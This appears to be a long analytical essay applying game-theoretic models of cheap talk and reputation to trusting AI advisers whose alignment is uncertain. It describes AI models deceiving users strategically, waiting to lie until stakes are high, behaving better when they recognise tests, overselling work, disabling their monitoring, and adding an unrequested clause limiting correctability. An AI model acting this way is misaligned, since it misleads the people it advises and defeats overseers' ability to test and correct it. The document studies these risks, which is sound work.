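Suppose that a bad lease might cost her either £50,000 or, if it makes her liable for repairs to the whole building, £500,000. The gain from a good lease is still £10,000. She considers the two possible losses equally likely, whether or not the lease is good, so she asks the AI how much she could lose as well as whether the lease is good. An aligned AI answers both questions truthfully. A misaligned AI always says that the lease is good and that she could lose at most £50,000. At μ = 0.9 the limit is ten times the gain, or £100,000, so she will sign if she believes the £50,000 figure.

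But she should doubt the figure for the same reason she doubts the recommendation. In 400 consultations, 100 of the leases are good and carry the smaller risk, and both kinds of AI say so. The other 300 are bad, carry the larger risk, or both. A misaligned AI also gives this answer about 30 of them: 10 good leases with the larger risk, 10 bad ones that cost £50,000 and 10 bad ones that cost £500,000. If the AI is misaligned, she would lose about £34,000 on average by signing one of these 130 leases. She would need to be more than 98% sure that the AI was aligned before signing made sense.

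So the limit still protects the owner despite the lie if she already knows that a lease can carry a liability like this. If the possibility has never occurred to her, she has only the AI's figure to go on, and the limit doesn't protect her against a larger liability. An AI can play down problems without an elaborate plot. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current systems oversell their work, downplay or omit problems, and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult, or hard for a program to check.

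Dividing a large request into small ones does not by itself get around the limit. A tenth of the lease, with a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the loss, has the same ratio of loss to gain as the whole. The danger comes from requests that do more harm together than separately. Suppose an AI agent asks a company for ten permissions. Each would save the company £1,000 and, if abused on its own, cost it £5,000. With all ten, the agent could empty the company's accounts, which hold £1 million. At μ = 0.9 and the same even prior odds, each request's ratio of 5 is within the limit, but the full set's ratio of 100 is far over it. A manager who keeps track of what she has already granted will see that the last permission is worth £1,000 and puts almost everything at risk. If ten managers approve one permission each, they may all miss this.

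### Letting an AI choose which patients to treat

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an organisation that can limit an AI's influence in advance. Suppose a hospital knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients, but not which ones. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without further information, the hospital treats nobody and scores 0.

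The hospital finds an attribute that divides its patients into groups of 40% and 60%. It doesn't know how the attribute relates to the treatment, so it asks an AI for the success rate in each group and treats any group where the reported rate is at least half. In the best case, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who would benefit. An aligned AI reports this, and the hospital treats them and scores +0.4 per patient in the population.

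In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI is misaligned. It reports that the treatment works for nobody in the 40% group and for two thirds of the 60% group. The hospital treats the whole 60% group, none of whom benefit, and scores −0.6.

The hospital can't detect this lie from its records, because two thirds of 60% is 40%, the overall success rate it already knows. The AI has misreported only which group the patients who benefit belong to. The report would have been true if the attribute had worked differently, so an aligned AI could have made it. Checking reports against known data catches only misaligned systems whose reports contradict that data.

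If the hospital weighs only these two extremes, it breaks even when 0.4μ = 0.6(1 − μ), at a trust level of 0.6. The limit of μ/(1 − μ) for an AI that always says the opposite gives the same figure, because the possible loss is 1.5 times the possible gain. The comparison is slightly generous to the AI because it assumes the attribute is informative. If the attribute had nothing to do with who benefits, the hospital would gain nothing from an aligned AI and lose 0.12 from the same lie.

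The hospital can also give the AI a different attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients. The AI can't get the remaining patients treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them benefit, which is more than 40% of the population. The best case is now about +0.2 and the worst about −0.2, so the hospital breaks even at a trust level of one half. It does better with this attribute than with the original one as long as its trust is below two thirds.

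Fudenberg and Liang's general advice in this version is to let the AI single out only rare groups. If 25% of patients need a treatment and the attribute separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, a misaligned AI can cause the hospital to mistreat at most 1%. The limit applies to the combined size of the groups, so a hospital where 30% need treatment and which will accept mistreating at most 10% can let the AI single out one group of 10% or several smaller ones that add up to 10%. A cap on the total would also have stopped the agent that asked for ten permissions.

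When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, though, the cap suits hospitals that can't tolerate the worst case, but it doesn't improve the average outcome. Each extra patient whom an aligned AI could help is one whom a misaligned AI could harm, so a hospital that averages the two extremes should rely fully on the AI if its trust in the AI is above one half and ignore it otherwise.

Fudenberg and Liang changed their advice in a revised version of the paper, *Friend or Foe* (2026). The hospital now decides how many patients to treat, and the AI chooses only which ones. Fixing the treatment rate at 40% improves the worst case in the original example from −0.6 to −0.4, because the AI can no longer persuade the hospital to treat the larger group. Fudenberg and Liang show that the earlier arrangement is never better than this one, and that choosing the group sizes has no further benefit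 once the hospital controls the treatment rate and how informative the AI's inputs can be.

The second of these controls can make even a probably misaligned AI worth using. In one example, the treatment works for 4/9 of patients and the hospital's trust is only 3/8. If the AI can use any information, the hospital should ignore it. Suppose instead that the hospital supplies only information that can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can't identify any group in which fewer than a third would, and lets the AI choose a sixth of the patients to treat. An aligned AI picks patients who all benefit, for a score of 1/6. The worst a misaligned AI can do is pick a group in which a third benefit, for a score of −1/18. Weighted by the hospital's trust, the average is 1/36, slightly better than treating nobody. When a treatment usually fails, the hospital should therefore let the AI see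 information that identifies patients who would benefit and restrict information that identifies those who wouldn't, since a misaligned AI would use the latter to choose whom to treat. As the hospital's trust falls, it should stop relying on the AI first for groups in which the treatment nearly always works or nearly always fails, and last for those near 50–50.

These safeguards work only for an organisation that makes many similar decisions, knows the overall success rates and can judge how much its data might reveal. The shop owner has one lease to decide on and no such records, so her protection depends on how much she trusts the AI and on whether she knows what she could lose.

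## Trust earned by good advice and spent later

The shop owner consulted her AI once, but most people who use an AI adviser go back to it and can eventually compare its advice with what happened. This should support the credibility argument, because an AI that keeps lying will lose its audience. But it also gives a misaligned AI a reason to tell the truth until it finds a lie worth losing its audience for.

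Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* centers on this choice. In his models, a sender of uncertain motives earns trust by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A hostile sender that does this gives up what it could gain by lying now in return for influence later, and at some point it may benefit from using that influence to deceive. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, apply the idea to politics, where an enemy can gain by behaving like a friend.

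### Waiting for a larger grant

Suppose a charity makes one grant a month. Each month it has two applicants, one genuine and one a sham, and only its AI adviser can tell which is which. An aligned AI names the genuine one. A misaligned AI wants the money to go to the sham, and gains the full amount if it does. The charity always finds out afterwards whether the advice was right, and it never again listens to an AI that has deceived it. There is also a 20% chance each month that the charity replaces the AI for unrelated reasons. The charity's trust level is 0.9.

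A misaligned AI can deceive the charity only once, so it has to choose when.

| Grant | Gain from lying now | Best expected gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,000 | £4,096 |
| 2 | £2,000 | £5,120 |
| 3 | £4,000 | £6,400 |
| 4 | £8,000 | £7,200 |
| 5 | £9,000 | £7,600 |
| 6 | £9,500 | £0 |

At the third grant, waiting a month gives the AI an 80% chance to lie about an £8,000 grant. That chance is worth £6,400, more than it would gain by lying now, so it tells the truth. At the fourth, the next grant is only slightly larger, at £9,000. An 80% chance of that is worth £7,200, less than the £8,000 available now, so the AI lies after three good recommendations.

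Even if the charity worked all this out in advance, it would still do better to follow the AI's advice on the fourth grant, because it would then choose correctly nine times in ten, compared with half the time if it guessed.

A misaligned AI has less reason to wait if it expects to be replaced sooner. If the chance of replacement were 60% a month, waiting at the first grant would be worth at most £800, so the AI would lie at once and take £1,000 instead of £8,000 later. But the charity would keep discarding advisers that were probably aligned.

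### Lying more as trust grows

*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies a sender who can lie sometimes and still be believed. In one example, a health agency always wants the public to take precautions against a disease, but the public wants to take them only when the risk is high. People think the agency may follow a fixed rule of always warning them when the risk is high and sometimes when it is low. A strategic agency can imitate one that follows this rule.

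In the equilibrium that is best for the agency, it generally lies more often when its reputation is better. When its reputation is very high, it issues a warning whatever the risk, and the public still obeys. More honesty would add little to a reputation that good, so the agency uses its reputation up and loses the public's trust in the long run.

A patient agency can gain a lot before then. If the risk is high 30% of the time, honest warnings would lead the public to take precautions 30% of the time. An agency that could legally bind itself to a rule could raise this to 60% by also issuing false alarms in three sevenths of the low-risk periods. Mathevet and colleagues show that a very patient agency can do nearly as well without binding itself, if people think it may be following a rule with almost that many false alarms.

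This weakens one of the more reassuring results about cheap talk. In the roof example, a sender whose bias the receiver knew could not push her in its direction on average. But a sender with a good reputation can do this, at least until it loses that reputation.

Even a target who knows that someone is hostile may face a similar problem. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a known adversary, a spy who may have secret information about a target. The spy avoids using the information for a while to seem ignorant, and the target then acts more openly.

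### What a clean record is worth

Good advice is evidence of alignment only if a misaligned AI might have given bad advice on the same occasion. After three correct recommendations, the charity's trust in its AI is still 0.9, because a misaligned AI would have made the same three. If the fourth is also correct, the charity's trust should rise to 1, because a misaligned AI would have used that recommendation to take the £8,000.

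Let q be the probability that a misaligned AI lies in any one round, and suppose that the receiver always notices a lie. After n honest rounds, the odds that the AI is aligned are

μ/(1 − μ) × 1/(1 − q)ⁿ.

With μ = 0.9, the odds that the AI is aligned start at 9 to 1. If q is 30%, a misaligned AI has a 2.8% chance of getting through ten rounds without lying, so ten rounds without a lie raise the odds to about 319 to 1.

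| Chance of a lie in each round (q) | Trust after 10 honest rounds | Trust after 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1% | 0.909 | 0.961 |
| 10% | 0.963 | above 0.999 |
| 30% | 0.997 | above 0.999 |

The choice of q greatly affects what a careful receiver will risk. In the lease example, a trust level of 0.9 justified risking 10 times the possible gain, while a level of 0.997 justifies risking about 320 times. If the AI was waiting, a shop owner who assumes that a misaligned AI would have lied by now may therefore accept risks 32 times larger than she should.

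She can allow for this by admitting that she doesn't know q. Suppose she thinks a misaligned AI is equally likely to be impatient, lying in 30% of rounds, or patient, waiting to lie. Ten honest rounds then raise her trust to only about 0.946, and further honest rounds can never raise it above 0.947. This is because a long honest record rules out the impatient kind but leaves the patient kind exactly as likely, relative to an aligned AI, as it was at the start. So her limit on stakes never goes above 19 times the possible gain.

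The same applies to the politician whose AI accused his longtime adviser of disloyalty. He found the accusation more believable because he had come to trust the AI over months of correct advice. But that advice justifies his increased trust only if a misaligned AI would probably have slipped up in that time.

### Behaviour under test

Developers can test a model before release in situations where misbehaving seems to benefit it, rather than wait for a misaligned AI to have a real reason to lie. But an AI that recognises a test has nothing to gain by misbehaving and may lose its chance of being released, so good behaviour is informative only if the AI might have thought the situation was real.

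Research from 2025 found that models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its report on the model's safety and abilities, the model recognised many alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) reported that in a fictional scenario an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that awareness of a test causes models to take fewer covert actions.

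None of these results shows a model biding its time in Sobel's sense. Training might instead teach models to behave well in situations that look like tests. Either way, a model is less likely to misbehave in a test it recognises than in real use, so people who assume the two are equally likely to reveal misbehaviour will trust a model too much when it passes.

### Honest mistakes as cover

The charity's AI never made honest mistakes, so a single wrong recommendation exposed it, but real advisers do make honest mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to people such as company insiders, whose private information about a share is good but imperfect. They show that such people can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

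Suppose an honest adviser is right 80% of the time. A misaligned one has the same information but in a quarter of rounds says the opposite of what it believes, so it is right 65% of the time. If the listener is 90% confident that the adviser is honest, one wrong answer lowers that confidence to 84%, and three right answers more than restore it.

An adviser that kept lying this often would eventually be found out. After 100 rounds with 65 right answers, trust would be down to about 2%. But if it lied in only one round in twenty, it would be right about 77% of the time, and trust would be at 87% after a typical 100 rounds. By then it would have told five lies, perhaps in the rounds where lying helped it most. A listener can partly guard against this by checking whether the adviser does worse on big decisions than on small ones, but big decisions are usually rare, and even an honest adviser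 may find them harder to get right.

Benabou and Laroque conclude that when honesty is hard to verify, regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders. This reduces what insiders gain from lying and doesn't require the public to get better at spotting lies.

### Questions that never get settled

A track record also requires that listeners eventually learn whether the advice was right. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, study listeners who hear an endless series of messages about one unchanging fact and must then act without having learned the truth.

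Suppose a regulator asks an AI to report on a series of studies on whether a chemical is safe. Each study has a 75% chance of pointing to the right answer. An aligned AI reports them faithfully, so if the chemical is safe, about 75% of its reports say so. A misaligned AI that wants the chemical approved ignores the studies and says the chemical is safe in 75% of its reports. After thousands of reports, the regulator knows that either the chemical is safe or the AI is misaligned, but more reports will not help it tell which.

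If the regulator began with a trust level of 0.9 and thought the chemical had an even chance of being safe, the odds that it is safe are now 10 to 1, the same as the shop owner's odds after hearing the single word "good". The endless reports have removed the doubt caused by errors in the studies, but none of the doubt about the AI.

Cheng and Hsiaw call this strategy mimicking. They also describe mirroring, in which a malevolent sender who wants people to get the answer wrong reverses every report. If 75% of reports are favourable, either the chemical is safe and the AI is honest, or the chemical is dangerous and the AI is lying. The odds between these explanations are 9 to 1, as they were for the AI that always gave the opposite advice about leases. Receivers who start with different levels of trust can reach opposite conclusions from the same endless series of messages, even though they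 all reason correctly.

Letting receivers pay to check the facts doesn't prevent either strategy in this model, because too few of them check to make senders more honest. Making the sender care about its reputation can help by making mirroring less attractive, but it leads some senders to babble. A policymaker who distrusts the sender may prefer to allow it only one message, because an unlimited series gives a misaligned sender a better chance of convincing people.

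### An aligned adviser with a reputation to protect

So far the aligned adviser has always told the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that an adviser who shares the listener's aims may also have a reason to lie, if she wants people to listen to her later.

One of his illustrations is a financial adviser who may secretly be trying to get rid of surplus stock. Suppose her private information is right 80% of the time, her client's trust is 0.9, and a misaligned adviser would always say "buy". If an aligned adviser says "buy" and the share does well, her client's trust still falls to 0.88, because a misaligned adviser was more likely to have said it. If the share does badly, trust falls to 0.64. Her client's trust rises only if she says "don't buy".

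An aligned adviser who expects to give valuable advice in future may therefore say "don't buy" about a share she thinks will rise. Her client will anticipate this and learn less when she says "don't buy". If later decisions matter enough to her, the only equilibrium in the first round is babbling, in which the advice carries no information and even the misaligned adviser gains nothing by saying "buy".

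In the model, reputation also leads the misaligned adviser to give less biased advice at first, and it may help the client learn whether the adviser is misaligned. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the model's parameters.

The same could happen with an aligned AI that looks after a company's network. If it needed wider access to stop an attack, it might hesitate to ask, knowing that a misaligned AI would ask too. So people who watch closely for signs of misalignment may make an aligned AI less useful, and they will not see the advice it held back.

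### Starting with small stakes

A natural defence is to give an AI minor decisions first and larger ones once it has done well. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analyse a similar arrangement, but in their model everyone knows what the sender wants, and the receiver rather than the sender may have a hidden bias.

A biased receiver would like to use the sender's information to make decisions the sender doesn't want. If she does, the sender will see that she is biased and stop telling her anything useful. So she may make the decisions the sender wants as long as she has more to lose in future than she can gain now. When the possible bias is large, both parties do best if they start with small decisions and raise the stakes over time. The larger the possible bias, the smaller the first decisions should be and the faster the stakes should grow.

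The same incentive should work on a misaligned AI that hopes to advise on more important decisions later. In the charity example, rising grants led the AI to give good advice for three months. If the charity had divided the same total of £33,500 into six equal grants, a misaligned AI would have lied about the first one and taken £5,583. With rising grants, it waits and takes £8,000, but it has only a 51% chance of still being the adviser by then, so the charity's expected loss is £4,096.

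The arrangement is much less useful for finding out whether the AI is aligned. Atakan and colleagues' sender doesn't want the biased receiver to reveal herself early, because he does better by keeping communication going. To expose a misaligned AI while little is at stake, a charity would have to make it believe that a small grant was the best chance it would ever get. A misaligned AI that knows larger grants are coming will behave well on the small one. The charity will then trust it with the larger grants, and once the stakes stop rising, the AI will have no reason left to behave well.

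### Would AIs be more dangerous than human advisers?

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the post that describes the politician, argues that trusting the AI will be in people's interest, so a salesman is the wrong picture of AI persuasion. In the post's story, the politician learned to listen to the AI after he dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill and his state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Rivals who trust their AIs also get more done than those who stop to question them. The post assumes AIs that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely.

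If a misaligned AI would be just as useful as an aligned one until it was ready to lie, its usefulness is not evidence of alignment. The post's argument doesn't depend on such evidence, because the limit on stakes is a multiple of what the receiver stands to gain. If trust stays at 0.9, advice worth five times as much justifies risking a loss five times as large. A politician can therefore have good reason to rely more and more on an AI as it becomes more capable, even if their trust in it has not risen.

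A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* replied that AIs would be in much the same position as human technical advisers. These advisers are often misaligned too, because they exaggerate the threats their own field deals with, for instance, or have political biases. Politicians trust them too much or too little, which causes problems but has not destroyed any democracies. The commenter expected AI to be similar unless decision makers could no longer follow the issues even with help from advisers who argued against one another. The commenter also doubted that developers would let AIs say whatever they liked about the most important questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

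The post's author answered that human advisers have done limited damage because each can influence only a few decision makers, who still mostly decide for themselves whom to believe. An AI could advise a politician, summarise his documents and choose which counterarguments he sees. It would also need to succeed only occasionally, on particular decisions, while people would have to stay on guard all the time.

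By the end, the commenter agreed with the author that there would be a strong temptation to defer to the more capable systems the author had in mind, but objected to calling this persuasion, since the temptation would come from the AI's competence. The label makes little difference to the credibility argument, because a politician who defers to an AI is not discounting what it says.

The comparison with human advisers is most reassuring when their biases are familiar. A minister expects a general to stress military threats and can allow for it, much as premise 3* requires. She can also ask the finance department, which has a different bias. If an AI has given good advice on every subject, she has no such clue to its bias, and if her staff and the finance department use the same AI, their agreement with it is little evidence that it is right. Experience with human advisers is a better guide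 to AIs with biases like a profession's than to one that behaves like Sobel's hostile sender, and people who have seen only good advice may not know which kind they have.

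## Partial misalignment and bias of unknown size or direction

The advisers discussed so far have mostly been either honest or intent on deceiving. An AI could instead serve its users well in most matters but pursue its own aims in a few, or have a slight bias in the same direction on everything. Existing systems may be closer to these cases. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, the AI researcher evhub (2025) called most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" despite some issues, but was still very worried about later ones. The post that accused current AIs of overselling their work is gloomier, but both descriptions could fit a system that behaves well except on certain kinds of task.

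### An AI that is misaligned on one subject

Suppose an AI advises a user on twenty subjects and is aligned on all of them except insurance, where it always tells her to buy. If she knows this, she can ignore its advice on insurance and rely on it fully elsewhere. If she knows only that it is misaligned on one of the twenty, then as far as she can tell, any answer has a 1 in 20 chance of being on that subject. For yes-or-no decisions like the shop owner's lease, her limit on stakes is then 20 times the possible gain on every subject, which is too cautious for the nineteen aligned subjects and far too trusting for insurance.

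Good advice on other subjects may not help her. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the AI has one bad subject, equally likely to be any of the twenty, so each has a 1 in 40 chance of being bad. She checks ten subjects thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. The chance that the AI has a bad subject falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but only ten subjects could now be the bad one, so the chance for each of them rises to 1 in 30. Her limit on the unchecked subjects therefore drops from 40 times the gain to 30 times.

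If misalignment affected everything the AI did, good behaviour on ten subjects would instead be reassuring about the other ten. Which case is more realistic depends on how well training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It is therefore risky to infer anything about how an AI behaves on insurance from its good behaviour elsewhere.

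Training seems to carry over better when developers know what they are trying to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But somebody had already noticed each of these failures and built a test for it, which developers can't do for a bias they don't suspect, such as one towards insurance.

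### Subtracting a bias

An AI might also have a slight bias in everything it says. Suppose the homeowner asks an AI, instead of the roofer, how badly her roof is damaged, and it reports the true figure plus its bias, b. If it reports 0.60 and she knows b, she can subtract b to find the true figure, which is 0.50 if b is +0.1 and 0.70 if b is −0.1.

If she thinks +0.1 and −0.1 are equally likely, she can't tell which of the two it is. The best she can do is order a repair of 0.60 and be wrong by 0.1 either way, for a loss of 0.01. Subtracting 0.1 regardless would make her exactly right half the time and wrong by 0.2 the other half, which doubles her average loss to 0.02. (Reports near the ends of the scale are an exception. A report of 1.05 can only come from an upward bias, because the damage is never more than 1.)

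More generally, she should subtract the average of the biases she considers possible. This removes only the part of the bias she expects, so her remaining loss is the variance of the possible biases, the average squared distance from their average. If she knew that the AI exaggerates but not whether it adds 0.05 or 0.15, she would subtract 0.1 and lose only 0.0025. Her loss is four times as large when she doesn't know the direction, although the average size of the bias is the same.

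### Eight language models with a stated bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in 39,569 separate calls. Each prompt gave the true state, the payoffs and the model's bias, which was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. The model then sent one short message.

In Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium, a sender with any of the four positive biases would name only an interval. The models mostly stated the truth plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. It made almost no difference whether the prompt urged a model to maximise its own payoff or to be honest. On a scale from 0, where messages carry no information, to 1, where they reveal the state fully, the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, and the most informative equilibrium would have scored 0.18. (These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required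 format in 16% of its calls.)

A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it from such a report, and the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. How much this supports the credibility argument depends on the receiver in the study, which was a statistical procedure that Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted to each model's messages together with the true states. The procedure could estimate the offset from this data as easily as if it had been given b. If it had been fitted to unlabeled reports from all five bias levels mixed together, it could have done little better than subtract the average bias of 0.05, which would have left it with a loss of about 0.002.

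A user who takes reports at face value would have responded to the same messages with exactly the action the sender wanted. So adding a bias to the truth, as the models did, is harmless or manipulative depending on what the listener knows. The researchers also knew each bias, because they had chosen it and written it into the prompt. A user of a misaligned AI doesn't know the bias and has no list of true states to work it out from.

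Some of the models could be vague when prompted. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65–80%. The four models not built for extended reasoning almost never did. The formula is probably in the models' training data, so the correct answers may reflect recall more than strategic thinking. The hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 comparisons, because when the receiver has learned to correct for the bias, the sender can do no better than report the truth plus the bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models showed no inclination to be strategic in a setting where it would not have helped them, and that the study doesn't show what the models would do where vagueness would help.

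### When ignorance of the bias helps the listener

In the subtraction example, the AI's reports stayed the same whatever the homeowner knew. A strategic AI would adapt its reports to what she knows, and she may then be better off not knowing its bias. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarász, 2008) compares an expert who must disclose a bias with one whose bias can become known only through cheap talk. It finds that in many cases both the expert and the listener do better without disclosure. Hiding the bias lets a more biased expert communicate more precisely. It can also let a less biased expert do so if experts may be biased in opposite directions.

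This can happen in the roof example. If the homeowner knows that the AI's bias is 0.12, the best equilibrium has two messages, and her average loss is 0.035. Suppose she wrongly thinks the bias is 0.04. She then expects the four messages that an AI with that bias would use, and the AI picks whichever one gets it closest to the repair it wants. The AI's average loss falls from 0.050 to 0.023, and hers falls from 0.035 to 0.022. The AI chooses messages that are too high for some roofs, but she gains more from having four messages instead of two than she loses from the exaggeration.

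Uncertainty about direction can help even more. Suppose again that b is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, and that the AI knows which. It names the repair it wants, or the nearest value between 0.1 and 0.9, and she orders what it names. Neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. The AI gets its preferred repair or the nearest one in that range. When she hears 0.60, the damage is equally likely to be 0.50 or 0.70, so 0.60 is her best choice. When she hears 0.90, the AI is almost certainly biased upwards and the damage is somewhere between 0.8 and 1, so 0.90 is her best choice.

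The same arrangement works for any bias below 0.5 that is equally likely to point either way:

| Size of bias | Her average loss if she knows the direction | Her average loss if she doesn't | Average excess repair if the hidden bias is upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.12 |

With a bias of 0.3, the homeowner can learn something if she doesn't know the bias's direction, whereas knowing it leads to babbling, and she learns nothing. But unlike a well-informed receiver, she can be pushed in the sender's direction on average. If the hidden bias is +0.1, she orders repairs averaging 0.58 on roofs that need 0.5. If homeowners hired different roofers, some leaning one way and some the other, the errors would roughly cancel across the town, but if they all ask the same AI, they all overspend.

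The benefit also disappears when the bias is large enough. If an AI with a bias of 0.5 passes as one with a bias of 0.04, the homeowner's average loss is 0.127, well above the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring the AI. Li and Madarász's result is a reason to doubt that disclosing a modest bias always helps users, but it doesn't show that a severely misaligned AI is safe to believe.

Users can't necessarily find out how biased an AI is by asking it, even if the AI knows. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) studies experts who know whether their bias is high or low and can announce it before they learn the state. The paper proves that a single expert's announcement can't reveal its bias in any equilibrium where nobody randomises, unless the listener is going to ignore its advice anyway. A highly biased expert would rather pass as a less biased one, for the reason the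 roof example shows. The listener could reward confession by letting an expert who admits to a high bias use more intervals. But a reward large enough to make the highly biased expert confess would also make the less biased one want to confess falsely.

Two experts competing to be hired can both reveal their biases under some conditions, because each must weigh the gain from lying against the chance of being hired. AI products compete for users too, but this argument applies only if the AI system itself cares about being chosen and knows its own bias.

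### Advisers who may not care about the truth

In Li and Madarász's model, every expert wants the listener to take a higher action when the true state is higher, whatever the expert's bias. Other models of uncertain motives make different assumptions about what a sender might want, so their results differ.

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, consider investors who don't know whether a financial analyst's incentives are aligned with theirs. Any such uncertainty prevents even an aligned analyst from revealing everything. Coarse ratings like the "buy" and "hold" that brokerages use arise as equilibria. Under certain conditions, aligned analysts can credibly convey bad news, but they can never credibly convey good news. Similarly, the shop owner in the lease example could fully believe a warning, because a misaligned AI would never have given one, but always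 had some slight reason to doubt "good".

This asymmetry depends on listeners knowing which way a misaligned adviser would be biased. They plausibly know this about a shopping assistant run by a retailer, whose advice not to buy something deserves more trust than its advice to buy. With a general-purpose assistant, the user may not know which answer a misaligned system would prefer. In the example where b might be +0.1 or −0.1, low reports are no more trustworthy than high ones.

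When a sender wants the same thing whatever the truth, like the seller with two goods, slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences leaves only babbling. Diehl and Kuzmics derive this by assuming that the buyer thinks the seller's preference could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The seller was believable because he was exactly indifferent, and under this assumption exact indifference has probability zero, however narrow the range is. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had shown that some communication survives if the buyer gives one exact preference a high enough probability, so Diehl and Kuzmics's result depends on the buyer not thinking any single preference at all likely.

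The result also depends on the sender not caring about the truth. Diehl and Kuzmics contrast this sender with Crawford and Sobel's, who does care. In their example, the state lies between −1 and 1, and the sender says only "high" or "low". If the receiver knows there is no bias, she responds with 0.5 or −0.5. If the bias could be anything between −0.1 and 0.1, her responses shrink only to about 0.498 and −0.498. A biased sender shifts the line between high and low by the amount of the bias, but otherwise still prefers to tell her the truth.

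*Robust Communication* (Barton, 2022) finds that when a sender is indifferent to the truth, persuasion may not be robust, but it can become so if the sender cares about the truth even slightly, as a salesperson with a little sympathy for the buyer might. Sympathy tends to preserve communication when a broker is urging a client to make large trades in either direction. But a sympathetic insurance broker trying to sell policies with successively more coverage may be unable to persuade the client at all.

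A partially misaligned AI is more like Crawford and Sobel's sender than the seller, since its advice on most matters depends on what is true. Its messages should therefore stay informative when people are slightly unsure of its aims, and it keeps some influence over them. An AI that wanted only to keep users talking, whatever they had asked about, would be closer to the seller. But the prediction of babbling assumes listeners know that the sender, whatever its exact aims, doesn't care about the truth. People who think an AI probably does care will keep listening to it, and people who knew it didn't would have reason to be careful even without the theorem.

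### Does anyone know the bias?

All of these models assume that the sender, at least, knows its own bias, as a roofer knows that he wants to sell more repairs. An AI's bias, however, comes from training, and its developer may not have intended or measured it. If alignment training often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts, as Lindsey reports, a developer who has measured the bias in one context can't assume it is the same in another.

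Developers can also find misbehaviour without being able to explain it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said in October that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for some of its agents' misconduct. Developers can investigate by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so developers may learn less from reading it in future.

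The AI might not know its own bias either. Language models can often describe a bias they have been given in words. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked the reasoning models, outside the game, which action the receiver would want and which they themselves would want, the models got both right in 41 of 45 tries. But those models had been told the bias and only had to add it to the state. To report a bias picked up in training, a model would need some access to the effects of its training, or would have to infer them from its own behaviour as an outside observer would.

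An anecdote shows what the second of these can look like. Lundqvist (2026), *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model's willingness to be corrected more believable, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested clause that let a model decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent. When Lundqvist pressed it for a reason, Claude admitted adding the clause, said that its notes and the transcript recorded no reason, and guessed that it had probably copied a common idea. Lundqvist suspects that Claude does worse on tasks it dislikes. One case can't settle which explanation is right, but Claude inferred its answer from records that Lundqvist could have read himself.

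Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that the sender knows its own bias, so it doesn't describe an AI that is unaware of its bias. Suppose the AI sincerely believes that the roof's damage is 0.60 when it is 0.50. It has no reason to become vague, and it won't add another 0.1 when it learns that the homeowner has started subtracting 0.1. Its advice is therefore easier to correct than a strategic sender's, once somebody has measured the bias. But the fifth step of the credibility argument, that a large bias leads to babbling, no longer follows, because babbling came from the sender's temptation to exploit a listener who believed it. A sincere AI can keep its audience's trust despite a large bias, and it will sincerely deny being biased if the homeowner asks.

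To find the bias, she would have to compare its reports with what she later learns about the damage. Suppose what she learns is typically off by 0.3 in either direction. She would then need about 36 comparisons to tell a bias of 0.1 from no bias with reasonable confidence, which is more roofs than most homeowners will ever have to compare. A bias of 0.01 would take about 3,600. The smaller bias does a hundredth as much harm each time but takes a hundred times as many comparisons to detect, so each bias would do the same total harm before she could detect it.

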